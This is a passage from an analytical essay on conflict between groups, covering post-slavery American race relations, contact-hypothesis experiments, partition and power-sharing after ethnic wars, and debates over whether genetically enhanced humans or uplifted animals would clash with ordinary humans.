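In 1868, most eligible Black men in the South were registered to vote. In 1904, hardly any in Louisiana were, and in 1967, most Black adults in Mississippi were registered again. The difference in colour was the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain such large changes. The federal government's willingness to protect Black voters did change, as did whether white politicians and landowners could gain by excluding them.

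Hostility toward Black people outlasted slavery in the free states, which seems to count against this explanation. But Black people in the North were still excluded in other ways. Tocqueville observed that the free states did what they could to make them unwelcome. He wrote that Ohio did not let free Black people enter at all, but the state actually required Black newcomers to provide a $500 guarantee, which few could afford. In Philadelphia in the 1820s, about one in 21 Black residents died each year, compared with one in 42 white residents. The North is therefore good evidence that abolishing slavery was not enough to end the hostility, but it does not show what would have happened if freed people had also had equal rights.

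The comparison with Rome has a similar weakness. Roman freedmen usually looked like other Romans, but they also had a different legal status from freed slaves in America. A slave formally freed by a Roman citizen usually became a citizen, while the US Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that no Black American could be a citizen. Either appearance or legal status could explain why the descendants of Roman slaves merged into the rest of the population.

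Colour probably made the conflict last longer, because officials and mobs could see whom to exclude. But people could also draw the boundary where there was little difference to see. Tocqueville met an old man in the South who had several children with a woman he owned. The children were legally his slaves. He had wanted to free them but never overcame the legal obstacles, and as he was dying he imagined his sons being sold from market to market. They were as closely related to him as any white son would have been, and only the law put them on the other side of the boundary.

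Excluding Black people also produced what looked like evidence that they were inferior. Tocqueville wrote that white people would not give up their belief in Black inferiority until Black people changed, and that Black people could not change while white people held that belief. Southern states punished anyone who taught slaves to read, and white people could then point to the slaves' ignorance as proof that they were inferior by nature.

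### If the abilities had really been different

This history shows what happens when one group wrongly believes another is inferior, not what would have happened if Jefferson had been right about Black people's reasoning. Once Black Americans could vote and attend the same schools as white Americans, they did the same work and held the same offices, so equal laws suited both groups. The same laws might not protect uplifted dolphins who could not follow a contract, or ordinary humans competing for jobs with posthumans who learned ten times as fast. Then, removing legal barriers could leave one group dependent on the other, and schooling would not close the gap.

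But most of Jefferson's reasons for expecting conflict did not depend on ability. A second species that humans had bred to serve them would remember its injuries, and humans would have prejudices against it and property to defend. American history suggests that such memories, prejudices and interests alone could sustain a conflict for generations.

People who gained from slavery were also poor judges of what slaves could do. Humans who owned dolphins would have the same reason to underestimate them. It could be hard to tell a real difference in ability from the effects of how humans had treated the dolphins, at least until the dolphins had the same opportunities to learn.

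## Do hostile groups do better together or apart?

Tocqueville thought that Black and white Americans would have to either separate or mix completely. Other hostile groups have tried both. Psychologists and economists have tested mixing by bringing members of two groups together in experiments and measuring whether they become less prejudiced. Nobody can separate whole peoples in an experiment, so political scientists have compared civil wars that ended in partition with those that ended in other ways.

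### The contact hypothesis

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that people become less prejudiced against a group when they meet its members under the right conditions. Psychologists call this the *contact hypothesis*. Allport drew on studies which suggested that white Americans grew less prejudiced when they lived or worked alongside Black people. He did not think that all contact would help. Casual contact could simply confirm what people already believed, in which case "the more contact the more trouble". Later psychologists usually list his conditions as follows:

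- The groups have equal status in the setting where they meet, even if they are unequal outside it.
- They have a common goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

The boys at Robbers Cave met all four when they had to get a broken-down truck moving.

Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) and concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice. They also found that the benefit extended to the whole of the other group, and that contact helped even without Allport's conditions. But only 5 per cent of the studies were experiments. Most were surveys, in which people who had more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it, perhaps because tolerant people seek out more contact.

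Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, included only studies that randomly assigned contact between groups and measured its effects at least a day after it began. They found 27 such studies, and contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 comparisons they could make. However, larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Paluck and colleagues estimated the relationship as effect = −0.014 + 2.09 × standard error, where the standard error measures how imprecise a study is. This formula predicts an effect of about 0.61 for a study with a standard error of 0.3, about 0.20 for one with a standard error of 0.1, and almost none for a perfectly precise study, although this last estimate is very uncertain.

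Researchers can prevent some of this bias by *preregistering* a study, which means publicly recording beforehand what they will measure. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reviews 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants and counts only the results that researchers had named in advance as their main ones. The newest review, *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026), covers 61 experiments with face-to-face contact, preregistered or not.

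The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The last column shows what each effect would mean for a yes-or-no question that half of people would answer tolerantly without any contact.

| Studies | Average effect | Tolerant answers after contact |
|---|---|---|
| 515 studies of all kinds (2006 review) | 0.43 | 72% |
| Randomized, with delayed measurement (2019 review) | 0.39 | 70% |
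| Those about race, ethnicity, religion or immigrants | 0.25 | 63% |
| Those with a plan of analysis written in advance (three studies) | 0.016 | 51% |
| Preregistered, main results only (2025 review) | 0.08 | 54% |
| All face-to-face experiments (2026 review) | 0.29 | 65% |
| Those that were preregistered | 0.15 | 58% |

The figure of 0.08 comes from the 25 experiments that tested contact on its own. Where contact was combined with something else, such as job training, the effect was 0.13. Lowe and Clochard still disagree about preregistered studies, partly because they count different results from the same experiments. Lowe's rule leaves researchers less room to pick their best result, so the true effect of contact is probably closer to his figure. That effect is small, but it could be worth having if a school can get it by changing who sits next to whom.

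The evidence on Allport's conditions is mixed. In Lowe's review, face-to-face experiments that met all four did no better than the rest. Clochard even found smaller effects where the groups had a common goal. But experiments that met the conditions differed from the rest in many other ways. Experiments that deliberately varied one condition tend to support Allport. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues had supporters of rival parties work together on a ten-minute task, and told some pairs that only one partner's answers would count. Both kinds of contact made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only when the partners were equals.

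### Football in Iraq and cricket in India

In 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS) captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped ISIS. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, organised two-month football leagues for 42 amateur Christian teams. Mousa paired teams whose players felt they had similar amounts in common with Sunni Arabs, then randomly chose one team in each pair to get three Muslim players. The other team got three more Christians. The added Muslims had also fled ISIS and were as good at football as the added Christians. Local Christian leaders endorsed the leagues, so the teams came close to meeting all of Allport's conditions.

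Christians with Muslim teammates treated other Muslims in the league better than Christians on all-Christian teams did. They were 26 percentage points more likely to vote to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim on another team, and 13 points more likely to accept a mixed team next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. Some may just have kept playing with the same people, but 15 per cent of the mixed teams had recruited new Muslim players.

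Mousa then looked for changes away from football. Each player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car. Mousa also invited the players and their families to a mixed dinner, and let the players give their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organisation or to a charity that helped both religions. Having Muslim teammates made no detectable difference to any of these choices. It also did not make players more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less likely to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered. It did make them more likely to think that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary.

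A trip to Mosul took time, petrol and some courage, while a vote for a fellow player required none of these. The results may therefore reflect how much effort, expense and risk people will accept to act on their tolerance, as well as how far that tolerance spreads. In a less reliable analysis that Mousa had not planned, Christians on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant towards Muslim strangers.

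Lowe's own experiment tested contact across the nearly uncrossable boundary of caste, with 1,261 young Indian men. Lowe assigned some of them at random to month-long cricket leagues and the others to a comparison group that did not play. Within the leagues, chance also decided three other things:

- whether a man's teammates came from his own caste or from others;
- which castes his opponents came from;
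- whether the organisers paid players for their own performance or for their team's.

Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50 per cent more men of other castes for a future team than men on single-caste teams did. Playing against other castes seemed to have the opposite effect, but the estimates were imprecise. Paying teammates individually, which made them compete with each other, did not undo the benefit of playing on the same side. Being on a mixed team also led men to trade and make friends with men of other castes outside their team, but these effects were weaker and did not extend beyond people they might meet in the village.

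### Beyond the people met

Lowe found that contact had a smaller effect on feelings or behaviour towards a whole group than on relations that included the people met. The difference was 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations. But only a few experiments measured both, and Clochard found that contact works for the whole group too. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that someone who befriends a member of a hostile group can decide that the friend is an exception.

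The effects of contact sometimes spread to people who weren't part of it. In India, Jensen paired Hindus who were starting call-centre jobs with either a Hindu or a Muslim partner. A year later, those with Muslim partners had a better opinion of Muslims. Their close friends and relatives did too, though the change was smaller, even though they hadn't met any more Muslims themselves.

In Nigeria, Grady and colleagues worked with whole communities in which farmers and herders were in conflict. According to a 2024 draft of Lowe's review, ten communities set up mixed committees with $27,000 to spend on projects such as boreholes, held public forums and received help with mediation. After 18 months, people there felt safer than people in five other communities, and more herders came to the farmers' markets. Most of these people had not taken part in the programme. The estimate is rough because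 there were only fifteen communities, but this is one of the few trials with any measure of physical safety. Most others measured attitudes and small friendly acts, which are weak evidence of whether two groups would stop fighting.

Longer contact does not always help. In Afghanistan, local people spent more than 300 hours in job training with migrants and thought no better of migrants afterwards. Contact can even backfire. *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration* (Mousa, Naumann and Scacco, 2025) reports on Lebanese and Syrian youths who were placed in mixed or separate classes for a 12-week support programme. Two weeks after it ended, those in mixed classes were less prejudiced but also five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The Lebanese accounted for this drop, perhaps because they felt they had already had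 enough contact.

For *Creating Cohesive Communities* (2025), Ghosh, Kundu and colleagues sent Hindu and Muslim boys in West Bengal to two-week camps. The camps reduced bias, and a year later the boys who went still had more friends of the other religion than boys who had not. But boys on teams that were half Muslim did no better overall than boys on teams that were one-fifth Muslim, and the extra contact made the Hindu boys less willing to play with a Muslim stranger. Lectures about an India that included everyone may have helped more than the extra contact did.

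Contact may reduce hostility even when people don't meet in person. Majumdar (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice and Support for Religious Nationalism Through Conversations on WhatsApp*, paired Indian Hindus with Muslims or with other Hindus for five days of text messages. Those who texted with a Muslim felt warmer towards Muslims, although by Majumdar's estimates about two-fifths of the effect had gone after two weeks. In Lowe's review, online contact had larger effects than contact in person. Researchers don't yet know whether this is because people are less anxious online or just more inclined to give the answers that experimenters want. If the benefit is real, two species that could not comfortably share a room could still get to know each other online.

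### Kaufmann's case for separation

Mousa's footballers were willing to play with Muslims in their own towns, but having Muslim teammates did not make them more willing to visit Mosul. This roughly fits the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann's argument in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996) that after an ethnic civil war, people cannot feel safe while the two groups live among each other, whatever they think of each other as individuals.

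The argument begins with the difference between ethnic and ideological wars. In a war between communists and their opponents, a villager can change sides, so each army competes for the villager's loyalty. In an ethnic war, each army assumes that people are loyal to the group they were born into. Even someone who wants no part in the war has to rely on their own group for protection, because the other side will treat them as an enemy. Atrocities then make both groups surer that they were right to be afraid.

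When hostile groups live in the same towns, neither can protect its people without controlling the other's neighbourhoods, which is an acute form of the security dilemma. A peace agreement that requires both sides to disarm and sends refugees home leaves them as exposed as before. Once each group has a territory it can defend, attacks become harder and defensive preparations look less threatening. Kaufmann concluded that in the worst cases foreign powers should help people move and then guard the line between the groups. The two territories need not become separate states.

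To support separation, Kaufmann counted 27 ethnic civil wars that had ended since 1944. Twelve ended when one side won outright, five in partition, two when a foreign army suppressed the fighting, and eight in an agreement that kept the country whole. He found no case in which the two sides had gone back to non-ethnic politics. But most of these wars ended without partition. The count also does not establish that separation kept the peace where partition did occur, because the winners or a foreign army may have kept it.

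### Counting partitions

Nicholas Sambanis tested the argument in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (2000), using data on about 125 civil wars since 1944. He defined partition as a war outcome that changed both borders and where people lived, and counted 21 cases, including some that other states had never recognised. After allowing for other differences between the wars, he found that partition did not significantly reduce the risk that war would return.

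Thomas Chapman and Philip Roeder replied in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (2007) that Sambanis had grouped together arrangements that work differently. They looked only at wars over whether a people should have its own state, and counted only recognised independence as partition. They compared it with autonomy, a single central government, and *de facto* separation, in which a region governs itself without recognition. By these definitions, partition was the outcome least likely to lead to renewed war. Two recognised states no longer have a common government to fight over, while an unrecognised state has to keep defending its existence.

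In *Partitioning to Peace* (2008), Carter Johnson measured how completely each partition had separated the groups, and found that where the separation was complete, war did not return for at least five years. This supports Kaufmann, who cared more about where people lived than about whether a border was legally recognized.

Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl re-examined the question with new data in *What's in a Line?* (2009). They concluded that partition does not work in general, and that the favourable results depended on how researchers had classified a small number of cases. There are so few partitions that reclassifying one or two can change the result substantially. If a researcher counts ten partitions and one return to war, the failure rate is 10 per cent, and reclassifying two successes as failures raises it to 30 per cent.

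Ethiopia accepted Eritrea's independence in 1993 after a thirty-year war, but the two countries fought again from 1998 to 2000 and tens of thousands of soldiers died. The partition failed to end the conflict, because the same two sides returned to war, though someone who counts only civil wars could call it a success.

Even with better definitions, a simple comparison of countries that split with those that didn't could mislead. Countries usually split only after very bad wars, which might have returned under any arrangement, so partition could look worse than it is. But a rebel army strong enough to win independence may also be strong enough to deter another attack, which would make partition look better than it is. The studies therefore give little reason to expect that a border alone will bring peace. They don't settle whether complete separation would, and it usually does great harm.

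### India and Cyprus

When Britain left India in 1947, it gave the lawyer Cyril Radcliffe about five weeks to divide Punjab and Bengal between India and the new state of Pakistan. The government published his line two days after independence. Hindus and Sikhs fled to India and Muslims to Pakistan, and armed gangs attacked their trains and columns. Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian estimate that about 14.5 million people had moved by 1951. Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to two million.

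Kaufmann attributes the killing to how intermingled Punjab's peoples were and to the authorities' failure to organise and protect the transfers. Large-scale killing between Muslims and their former neighbours did stop there after Punjab's peoples had almost completely separated. But some 35 million Muslims stayed in India, and the partition left the ownership of Kashmir unsettled. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, most of them over Kashmir, and in May 2025 they attacked each other with missiles and drones. Sharing a religion did not hold Pakistan together either. In 1971 its army killed very large numbers of Bengalis, most of them Muslims, before East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh.

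Cyprus tried sharing power before it was divided. Turkish Cypriots were about 18 per cent of the population when the island became independent in 1960, and the constitution gave them 30 per cent of the seats in parliament and a vice-president with a veto. Many Greek Cypriots thought this unfair. The arrangement collapsed in fighting at the end of 1963, and many Turkish Cypriots withdrew into enclaves. In July 1974 Greek officers backed a coup to unite Cyprus with Greece. Turkey then invaded and occupied more than a third of the island. Some 160,000 or more Greek Cypriots fled south, and over 40,000 Turkish Cypriots went north. About 2,000 people disappeared in the violence of the 1960s and 1974.

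Very few people have died in fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots since the island was divided in 1974, which is the best evidence for Kaufmann's argument for separating hostile groups. But separation settled little besides the fighting. Only Turkey recognises the northern state, Turkish troops remain there, and families on both sides still claim the houses they left. In 2004, 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted a United Nations plan for reunification, but 76 per cent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. The north opened crossing points in 2003, and people have since crossed millions of times with hardly any violence, so the danger may have faded well ahead of any political settlement.

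### Sharing power and dividing it

The political scientist Arend Lijphart looked for ways in which divided peoples could keep one state. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he described *power-sharing* as a combination of four arrangements:

- The leaders of all the main groups govern together in a coalition.
- Each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests.
- Groups get parliamentary seats, public jobs and money in proportion to their size.
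- Each group runs its own affairs, such as schools.

Lijphart based his model on the Netherlands, his own country. For about fifty years from 1917, Dutch Catholics, Protestants and secular groups had separate schools, newspapers, unions and sports clubs, while their leaders bargained with one another in The Hague. Lijphart thought that keeping ordinary people apart helped because it gave them fewer occasions to quarrel. This is almost the opposite of the contact hypothesis, although the two can be combined if the contact is between leaders.

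Judging by Cyprus, power-sharing is easier when every group is a minority and needs partners. Greek Cypriots were a large majority who thought they could govern alone. Vetoes can also paralyse a government. Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement largely ended a conflict that had killed about 3,500 people, but one side or the other has repeatedly brought down the joint government, sometimes for years. Critics such as Donald Horowitz argue that fixed shares of power reward politicians for appealing only to their own group. Still, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied 38 negotiated ends to civil wars and found that peace lasted longer when the sides agreed to share more kinds of power, including command of the army.

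*Autonomy* gives a group its own government within a larger state. It suits groups that live together in one region, such as the Swedish speakers of the Åland Islands in Finland. Its weakness is a commitment problem, since the central government can take it back. Eritrea had autonomy within Ethiopia from 1952, and the long war between them grew out of the emperor's decision to erode and then abolish that autonomy. Cederman and colleagues (2015) found that autonomy can prevent a war if it comes early enough, but that after a war it needs to be combined with a share of power in the central government.

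Outside enforcement can make hostile groups' promises to each other easier to believe. Barbara Walter (1997) found that agreements to end civil wars usually held when a foreign power guaranteed both sides' safety while they disarmed. After the Bosnian war, for example, NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce a settlement that combined power-sharing with two largely separate territories.

### Groups that police themselves

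In Fearon and Laitin's model, ethnic groups can cooperate without a foreign army or much contact. People meet in pairs, sometimes within their own group and sometimes across groups, and each person can deal honestly or cheat. They know the reputations of people in their own group. They can tell which group an outsider belongs to, but not whether that outsider has cheated before.

Under collective retaliation, if a member of group B cheats a member of group A, all the As stop dealing with all the Bs. Fear of such a breakdown can keep everyone honest, but a single theft or misunderstanding is enough to start it.

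The alternative is *in-group policing*, which works in these steps:

1. A member of B cheats a member of A.
2. The As go on dealing normally with the other Bs and leave the offender to them.
3. The Bs identify the offender and punish him, for example by fining him or refusing to deal with him for a while.
4. When the punishment is over, they take him back.

This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while the others keep to it. Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 unit and cheating brings an extra 3. A cheat whose own group boycotts him for his next five deals loses 5, so he would have done better to be honest. The As don't take revenge on innocent Bs because the other As would punish them for it. The Bs punish their own cheats because otherwise the As would go back to blaming all Bs.

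In-group policing is especially useful when groups seldom meet. If only one in ten of a man's deals is with As, a boycott by the As would have to last for more than thirty of his deals before he lost more than the 3 units he gained. His own group can make him lose that much in four. The system also limits the damage from mistakes, because a quarrel ends with one punishment.

Leaving each group to punish its own offenders works only if the group can find and punish them. It also gives a lot of power to whoever does the punishing, and members who suffer under their own leaders may have nowhere else to turn. And it doesn't prevent a conflict that a whole group wants. Sheriffs and juries in the American South could have punished white men who lynched their Black neighbours, but they usually chose not to, because many white people supported the violence or gained from it.

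### What a second species would have to work with

**Equal status** would depend largely on how the species came to exist. Dolphins uplifted to serve humans would have constant contact with them, as slaves had with their masters, but without the equality that Allport thought contact needed to reduce prejudice. But equality within a shared task may be enough, and partners can be equal without having the same abilities. A posthuman who was better than ordinary humans at everything would be harder to treat as an equal partner than a dolphin who was better at finding fish.

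**Shared goals** seem attainable. In Laguna, in southern Brazil, wild dolphins have herded mullet towards fishermen's nets for more than a century, and both catch more fish as a result. Uplifted dolphins could form crews with humans on purpose. Lowe's cricket study suggests that members of these mixed crews would get on well even if they competed for pay, while rival all-human and all-dolphin crews might not. A fisherman's regard for his own dolphin partner is less likely to extend to dolphins in general. People who believed that dolphins had a fixed nature could easily treat a trustworthy one as an exception.

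**Outside enforcement** would be the hardest condition to meet. NATO could enforce peace in Bosnia because it belonged to neither side, but there would be no third intelligent species to do the same between humans and dolphins. A human government could protect dolphins from human crews, as the federal government eventually protected Black voters in the South, but the dolphins would then depend on the goodwill of the other side. Federal protection of Black voters lapsed for most of a century after 1877. In-group policing would therefore matter more, and dolphins might be capable of it if they could recognise each other and remember offences.

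**Separable territory** would vary most between kinds of second species. Humans and dolphins already live apart, so a border at the shoreline would force hardly anyone to move, though the two would still have to negotiate over fishing and shipping. Artificial agents whose computers were in human cities would have no separate territory to retreat to. Posthumans would be scattered through human towns and, at first, human families. Separating them could resemble the partition of Punjab in 1947, except that the border might divide parents from children.

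## Would enhanced humans or uplifted animals come into conflict with ordinary humans?

Enhanced people would be born into human families, while uplifted animals would probably be born as somebody's property. Writers have predicted that both would come into conflict with ordinary humans. Annas and colleagues made the best-known prediction about enhanced people in 2002, to support a treaty that would ban creating them.

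### The case for a ban

Their argument has five steps:

1. If scientists can clone people, they will go on to alter the copied genes to make "better" children.
2. If this succeeds, the altered people will become a new species or subspecies.
3. The new species will probably see ordinary humans as savages, fit to enslave or kill.
4. Ordinary humans may see the new species as a threat and, if they can, attack it first.
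5. Because genocide is a predictable result, heritable alteration is a potential weapon of mass destruction, and the whole world has an interest in banning it.

The draft treaty would require every country to forbid starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberately altered genes. Annas and colleagues wanted both acts to become international crimes. The ban would cover treatment for inherited diseases as well as enhancement. They also argued that the experiments would be too dangerous for the children, and thought this reason enough for a treaty, so their case for a ban does not rest entirely on their prediction of war.

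The attack in the fourth step would be a preventive war, which a declining side starts while it can still win. Ordinary humans would have their best chance of winning at the beginning, when there were few enhanced people and nearly all of them were children. But those children would take about twenty years to grow up, and their group would probably take generations to become powerful, so there would be far more time to bargain than in a sudden power shift. Their parents would also be ordinary humans, many of them rich, with strong reasons to protect them.

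Annas and colleagues hoped that governments could at least agree about cloning humans, which nearly all of them condemned. But in November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend talks on a treaty against it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2003). Governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reports that in February 2005 the committee backed only a declaration with no legal force. Enforcement has fallen to individual countries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

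### Would enhanced people be a separate species?

The second step assumes that changing enough genes would produce a new species. Kornienko (2025) argues in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* that this is very unlikely to result from governments simply letting parents edit their children's genes. Neanderthals differed from us at about three in every thousand letters of DNA, while two living people differ at about one. Kornienko sets a generous threshold for a new species of two in every thousand, or six million letters in all. Even 10,000 edits would provide less than half a per cent of the roughly three million additional differences needed to reach it.

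The number of differences matters less than whether the two groups stop having children together. This can happen quickly. In the Galápagos, finches from one island bred with local birds on another, and within two generations the hybrids bred only with each other because their large beaks did not attract local mates. Enhanced people might also come to find everyone else unattractive. Kornienko thinks some would still marry unenhanced people unless a very repressive government prevented it.

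Scientists could also create a barrier to interbreeding on purpose, for example by editing the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other. Parents would be unlikely to ask for this, because it would not benefit the child and would leave them unable to have children with almost anyone. A barrier might also arise by accident. Some advocates of enhancement have discussed putting new genes on an extra, artificial chromosome, which could reduce fertility with people who lacked it.

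If the danger is a separate species, a government could forbid only edits that impair fertility with ordinary people, but the treaty would forbid far more. *Is selecting better than modifying?*, an article on embryo editing, points out that there is no single human genome to protect, since each person's differs from the standard reference at four to five million places. Editing out an inherited disease usually means replacing a harmful version of a gene with one that many people already have, so it would make a child genetically more like the rest of the population.

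Kornienko adds that enhanced people would not all be alike, because some parents would want a musician, some an athlete, some a child tough enough for Wall Street, and others a kind child. But she accepts that the public might still treat them as a different species, as racists have treated human groups that hardly differ genetically. People can come to believe that a group has a distinct essence from just a category and a story about its origins, and "made in a clinic" would provide both.

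### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that enhanced and ordinary people would go to war, even if enhancement became common. One is that modern societies already have laws that stop citizens from enslaving or killing each other, and these laws work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence.

Laws protect many weak people, but only when those who control the law want them to. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled mentally deficient. Nazi Germany murdered more than 200,000 disabled people. Bostrom himself cites compulsory eugenics as a reason to distrust governments with power over reproduction. It is also a reason to doubt that a government run by enhanced people would protect everyone else.

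Even the most brilliant criminal today faces police, judges and soldiers who are collectively much stronger. If the gap in ability were so large that a few thousand posthumans could outwit or overpower all of them, the law would bind posthumans only as long as they chose to obey it. Bostrom accepts that ordinary safeguards would not be enough for a being, or a small group, that could take over the planet, and says that anyone who wanted to create one would have to make sure it had humane inclinations. That is sensible advice, but laws are supposed to protect people without relying on the good character of the strong.

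So the reply about law holds if the differences are like those between people today, but not if they are overwhelming. If the differences fall between these extremes, enhanced people could gain control without breaking any law, by winning most of the jobs as judges, generals and ministers. The physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Kornienko quotes, expected unimproved humans to be unable to compete and to "die out, or become unimportant". They would then be displaced without war, as in the ecological model of competition.

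Bostrom's second reply is that enhancement would produce a continuum of abilities instead of two camps. That would depend largely on whom people married. Suppose clinics edit the genomes of 1 per cent of one generation and then stop, and everyone marries at random. About 2 per cent of the next generation would have an edited parent. Five generations after the editing, about 28 per cent of people would have an edited ancestor, and after eight, about 92 per cent would, though most would have inherited few of the edits. If edited people and their descendants married only each other and had families of average size, they would still be 1 per cent of the population and would keep most of their advantages to themselves. Rich people already tend to marry other rich people, so actual marriage patterns would probably fall between these extremes.

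*Weak transhumanism* proposes creating a continuum deliberately. Nearly everyone would take many small enhancements over a long period, so that no generation contained both radically enhanced people and people left behind. Annas and colleagues had dismissed equal access as "pie in the sky". They noted that fewer than a tenth of the world's people had modern medical care, and that more than 40 million Americans had no health insurance. Kornienko replies that new technologies usually become cheaper, and that inequality already has large biological effects. The richest 1 per cent of Americans live about 12 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent. That gap has not caused a war, but it shows that a rich country can tolerate a large difference in health for a long time.

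The law could divide people sharply into enhanced and unenhanced even if their abilities varied continuously. Whether a clinic edited someone's genome is a yes-or-no fact, and a government could record it on a birth certificate. The American one-drop rule similarly classified anyone with known Black ancestry as Black, even though skin color varied continuously across the population.

Bostrom infers from the example of tall and short people that a well-organised society can contain many possible coalitions without any of them forming. But tall people have short friends, parents and children, and little to gain as a group. White Southerners did form a coalition after the American Civil War, because they had land, cheap labour and public offices to defend. Enhanced people would be more likely to unite if they had comparable interests to defend. Persecution could also unite them, so a treaty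 that criminalised their creation might give them a common cause.

Kornienko adds that mathematicians and basketball players have extraordinary abilities but have not founded supremacist movements, and that such movements tend to attract poorer and less educated people. This comparison is too narrow. Mathematicians' children do not inherit their parents' status by law, and few mathematicians control other people's livelihoods. The slaveholding planters of the American South were rich and often well educated, and they firmly believed in their own superiority.

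### Equal rights for unequal people

Some opponents of enhancement worry more about equality than about war. The magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea would most threaten the welfare of humanity, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technology (Bostrom 2004, *Transhumanism*). Fukuyama (2004), in an essay also called *Transhumanism*, argues that equal rights rest on the belief that all humans share an essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. Societies took a long time to accept that being human was enough to qualify for equal rights. If some people changed that essence to become superior, they might claim superior rights, and others might feel they had to keep up.

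Bostrom replied in a 2005 paper that giving moral recognition to one group does not require taking it from another. Western societies extended it to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and could extend it to posthumans as well. But in those cases the people who already had recognition had looked down on those who gained it, whereas posthumans might look down on ordinary humans. The nearest precedent is probably the arrival of European settlers among peoples they considered inferior, which often led to conflict.

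The philosopher Allen Buchanan offers a principle that would protect ordinary humans if everyone accepted it. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he argues that everyone above the threshold of capacities needed to be a person has the same moral status, however far above it they are. A posthuman who could reason ten times as well as a human would have the same moral status as that human, much as a citizen of fifty gets no more votes than one of eighteen.

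This principle depends on what gives a being its moral status. If status comes from being the kind of creature that can reason and answer for its actions, a threshold makes sense. If it depends on how much a being has to gain or lose, posthumans with richer and much longer lives might count for more. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Nicholas Agar argues that there may be a higher status that ordinary persons cannot describe because they lack the capacity it depends on. He concludes that people should not risk creating beings who might have it.

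Nobody can point to such a being to settle the matter, and the risk of conflict depends more on what the two groups believe than on which philosopher is right. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal while he owned slaves. Still, Buchanan's threshold has a practical advantage as a focal point, because "one person, one set of rights" is a simple rule and each side can see when the other breaks it. If cleverer beings got more rights, the two groups would have to argue about how much cleverer one of them was and how many more rights it should have.

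### Uplifted animals as citizens

Dvorsky wants uplifted animals to join human society as equals. He argues for this by extending a question from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it. In Dvorsky's version, the choosers might turn out to be apes. He thinks they would want access to uplift, because intelligence is useful whatever one's aims, and that this also answers the objection that apes cannot consent.

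But the imaginary choosers already think like humans, so they value what human intelligence makes possible. A bonobo with food, companions and a safe forest might not miss that intelligence. Rawls also designed the choice for people who can cooperate under shared rules, and animals would acquire much of that ability only through uplift.

In *Should we enhance animals? (2009)*, Chan proposes a definition of animal enhancement as a framework for judging individual cases. She argues that if enhancing humans can be a moral duty, enhancing animals can be one too. Her argument has no force against someone who denies any duty to enhance humans. It also leaves open whether a particular change is good for the animal. Making a cow resistant to disease benefits the cow, but making it produce more milk may only increase profits. Making an ape intelligent enough to work in a warehouse could do either,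 depending on whether the ape kept its wages.

Animals have no say in human politics, although governments decide where they may live and whether people may kill them. Paez and Magaña (2026) propose that people should act as trustees for animals when choosing the principles by which humans and animals are to live together. But trustees may misunderstand what animals want, and the animals cannot dismiss them. Paez and Magaña argue elsewhere that if technology could enable animals to take part in democratic politics themselves, humans would have a duty to use it, though other duties could outweigh this one. The animals could then express their own interests, organise to defend them and hold their representatives to account.

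Animals that gained political ability could become rivals to humans. Pigs do not fight humans over slaughterhouses, because they cannot organise. Uplifted pigs could organise, and might campaign on behalf of the billions of ordinary pigs that humans would still be eating. Uplift could therefore start conflicts over harms that humans have inflicted for centuries. It could also give both sides better ways to end those conflicts, because uplifted pigs would be able to make agreements and punish members of their own species who broke them.

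### The risk of a servant caste

The writer Paul Raven makes the most detailed attack on Dvorsky's proposal in *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* (Futurismic, 2011). He compares uplift to empire, whose defenders also said they were helping backward peoples. He argues that if apes are already persons, they have a right to refuse a change to their whole way of being, and if they are not yet persons, humans are simply assuming that a human mind is better than an ape's. He adds that the apes would bear all the risk and could not find out whether they liked the result until it was too late.

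Dvorsky replied that he was motivated by compassion and found it repugnant to leave animals to suffer in the wild. He challenged his critics to give up their phones, shoes and education and live in the forest. Raven answered that a human's inability to enjoy an ape's life is no evidence that apes are unhappy with it.

Raven's point about consent is strongest when scientists would alter living apes. Editing embryos would not take any existing ape away from the life it knew, and no child of any species consents to its genes. But the ape mothers who had to carry and raise the edited children would still have no choice. Raven said he would see things differently if apes could decide for themselves, for instance by picking up a brain-boosting headset that someone had left lying around.

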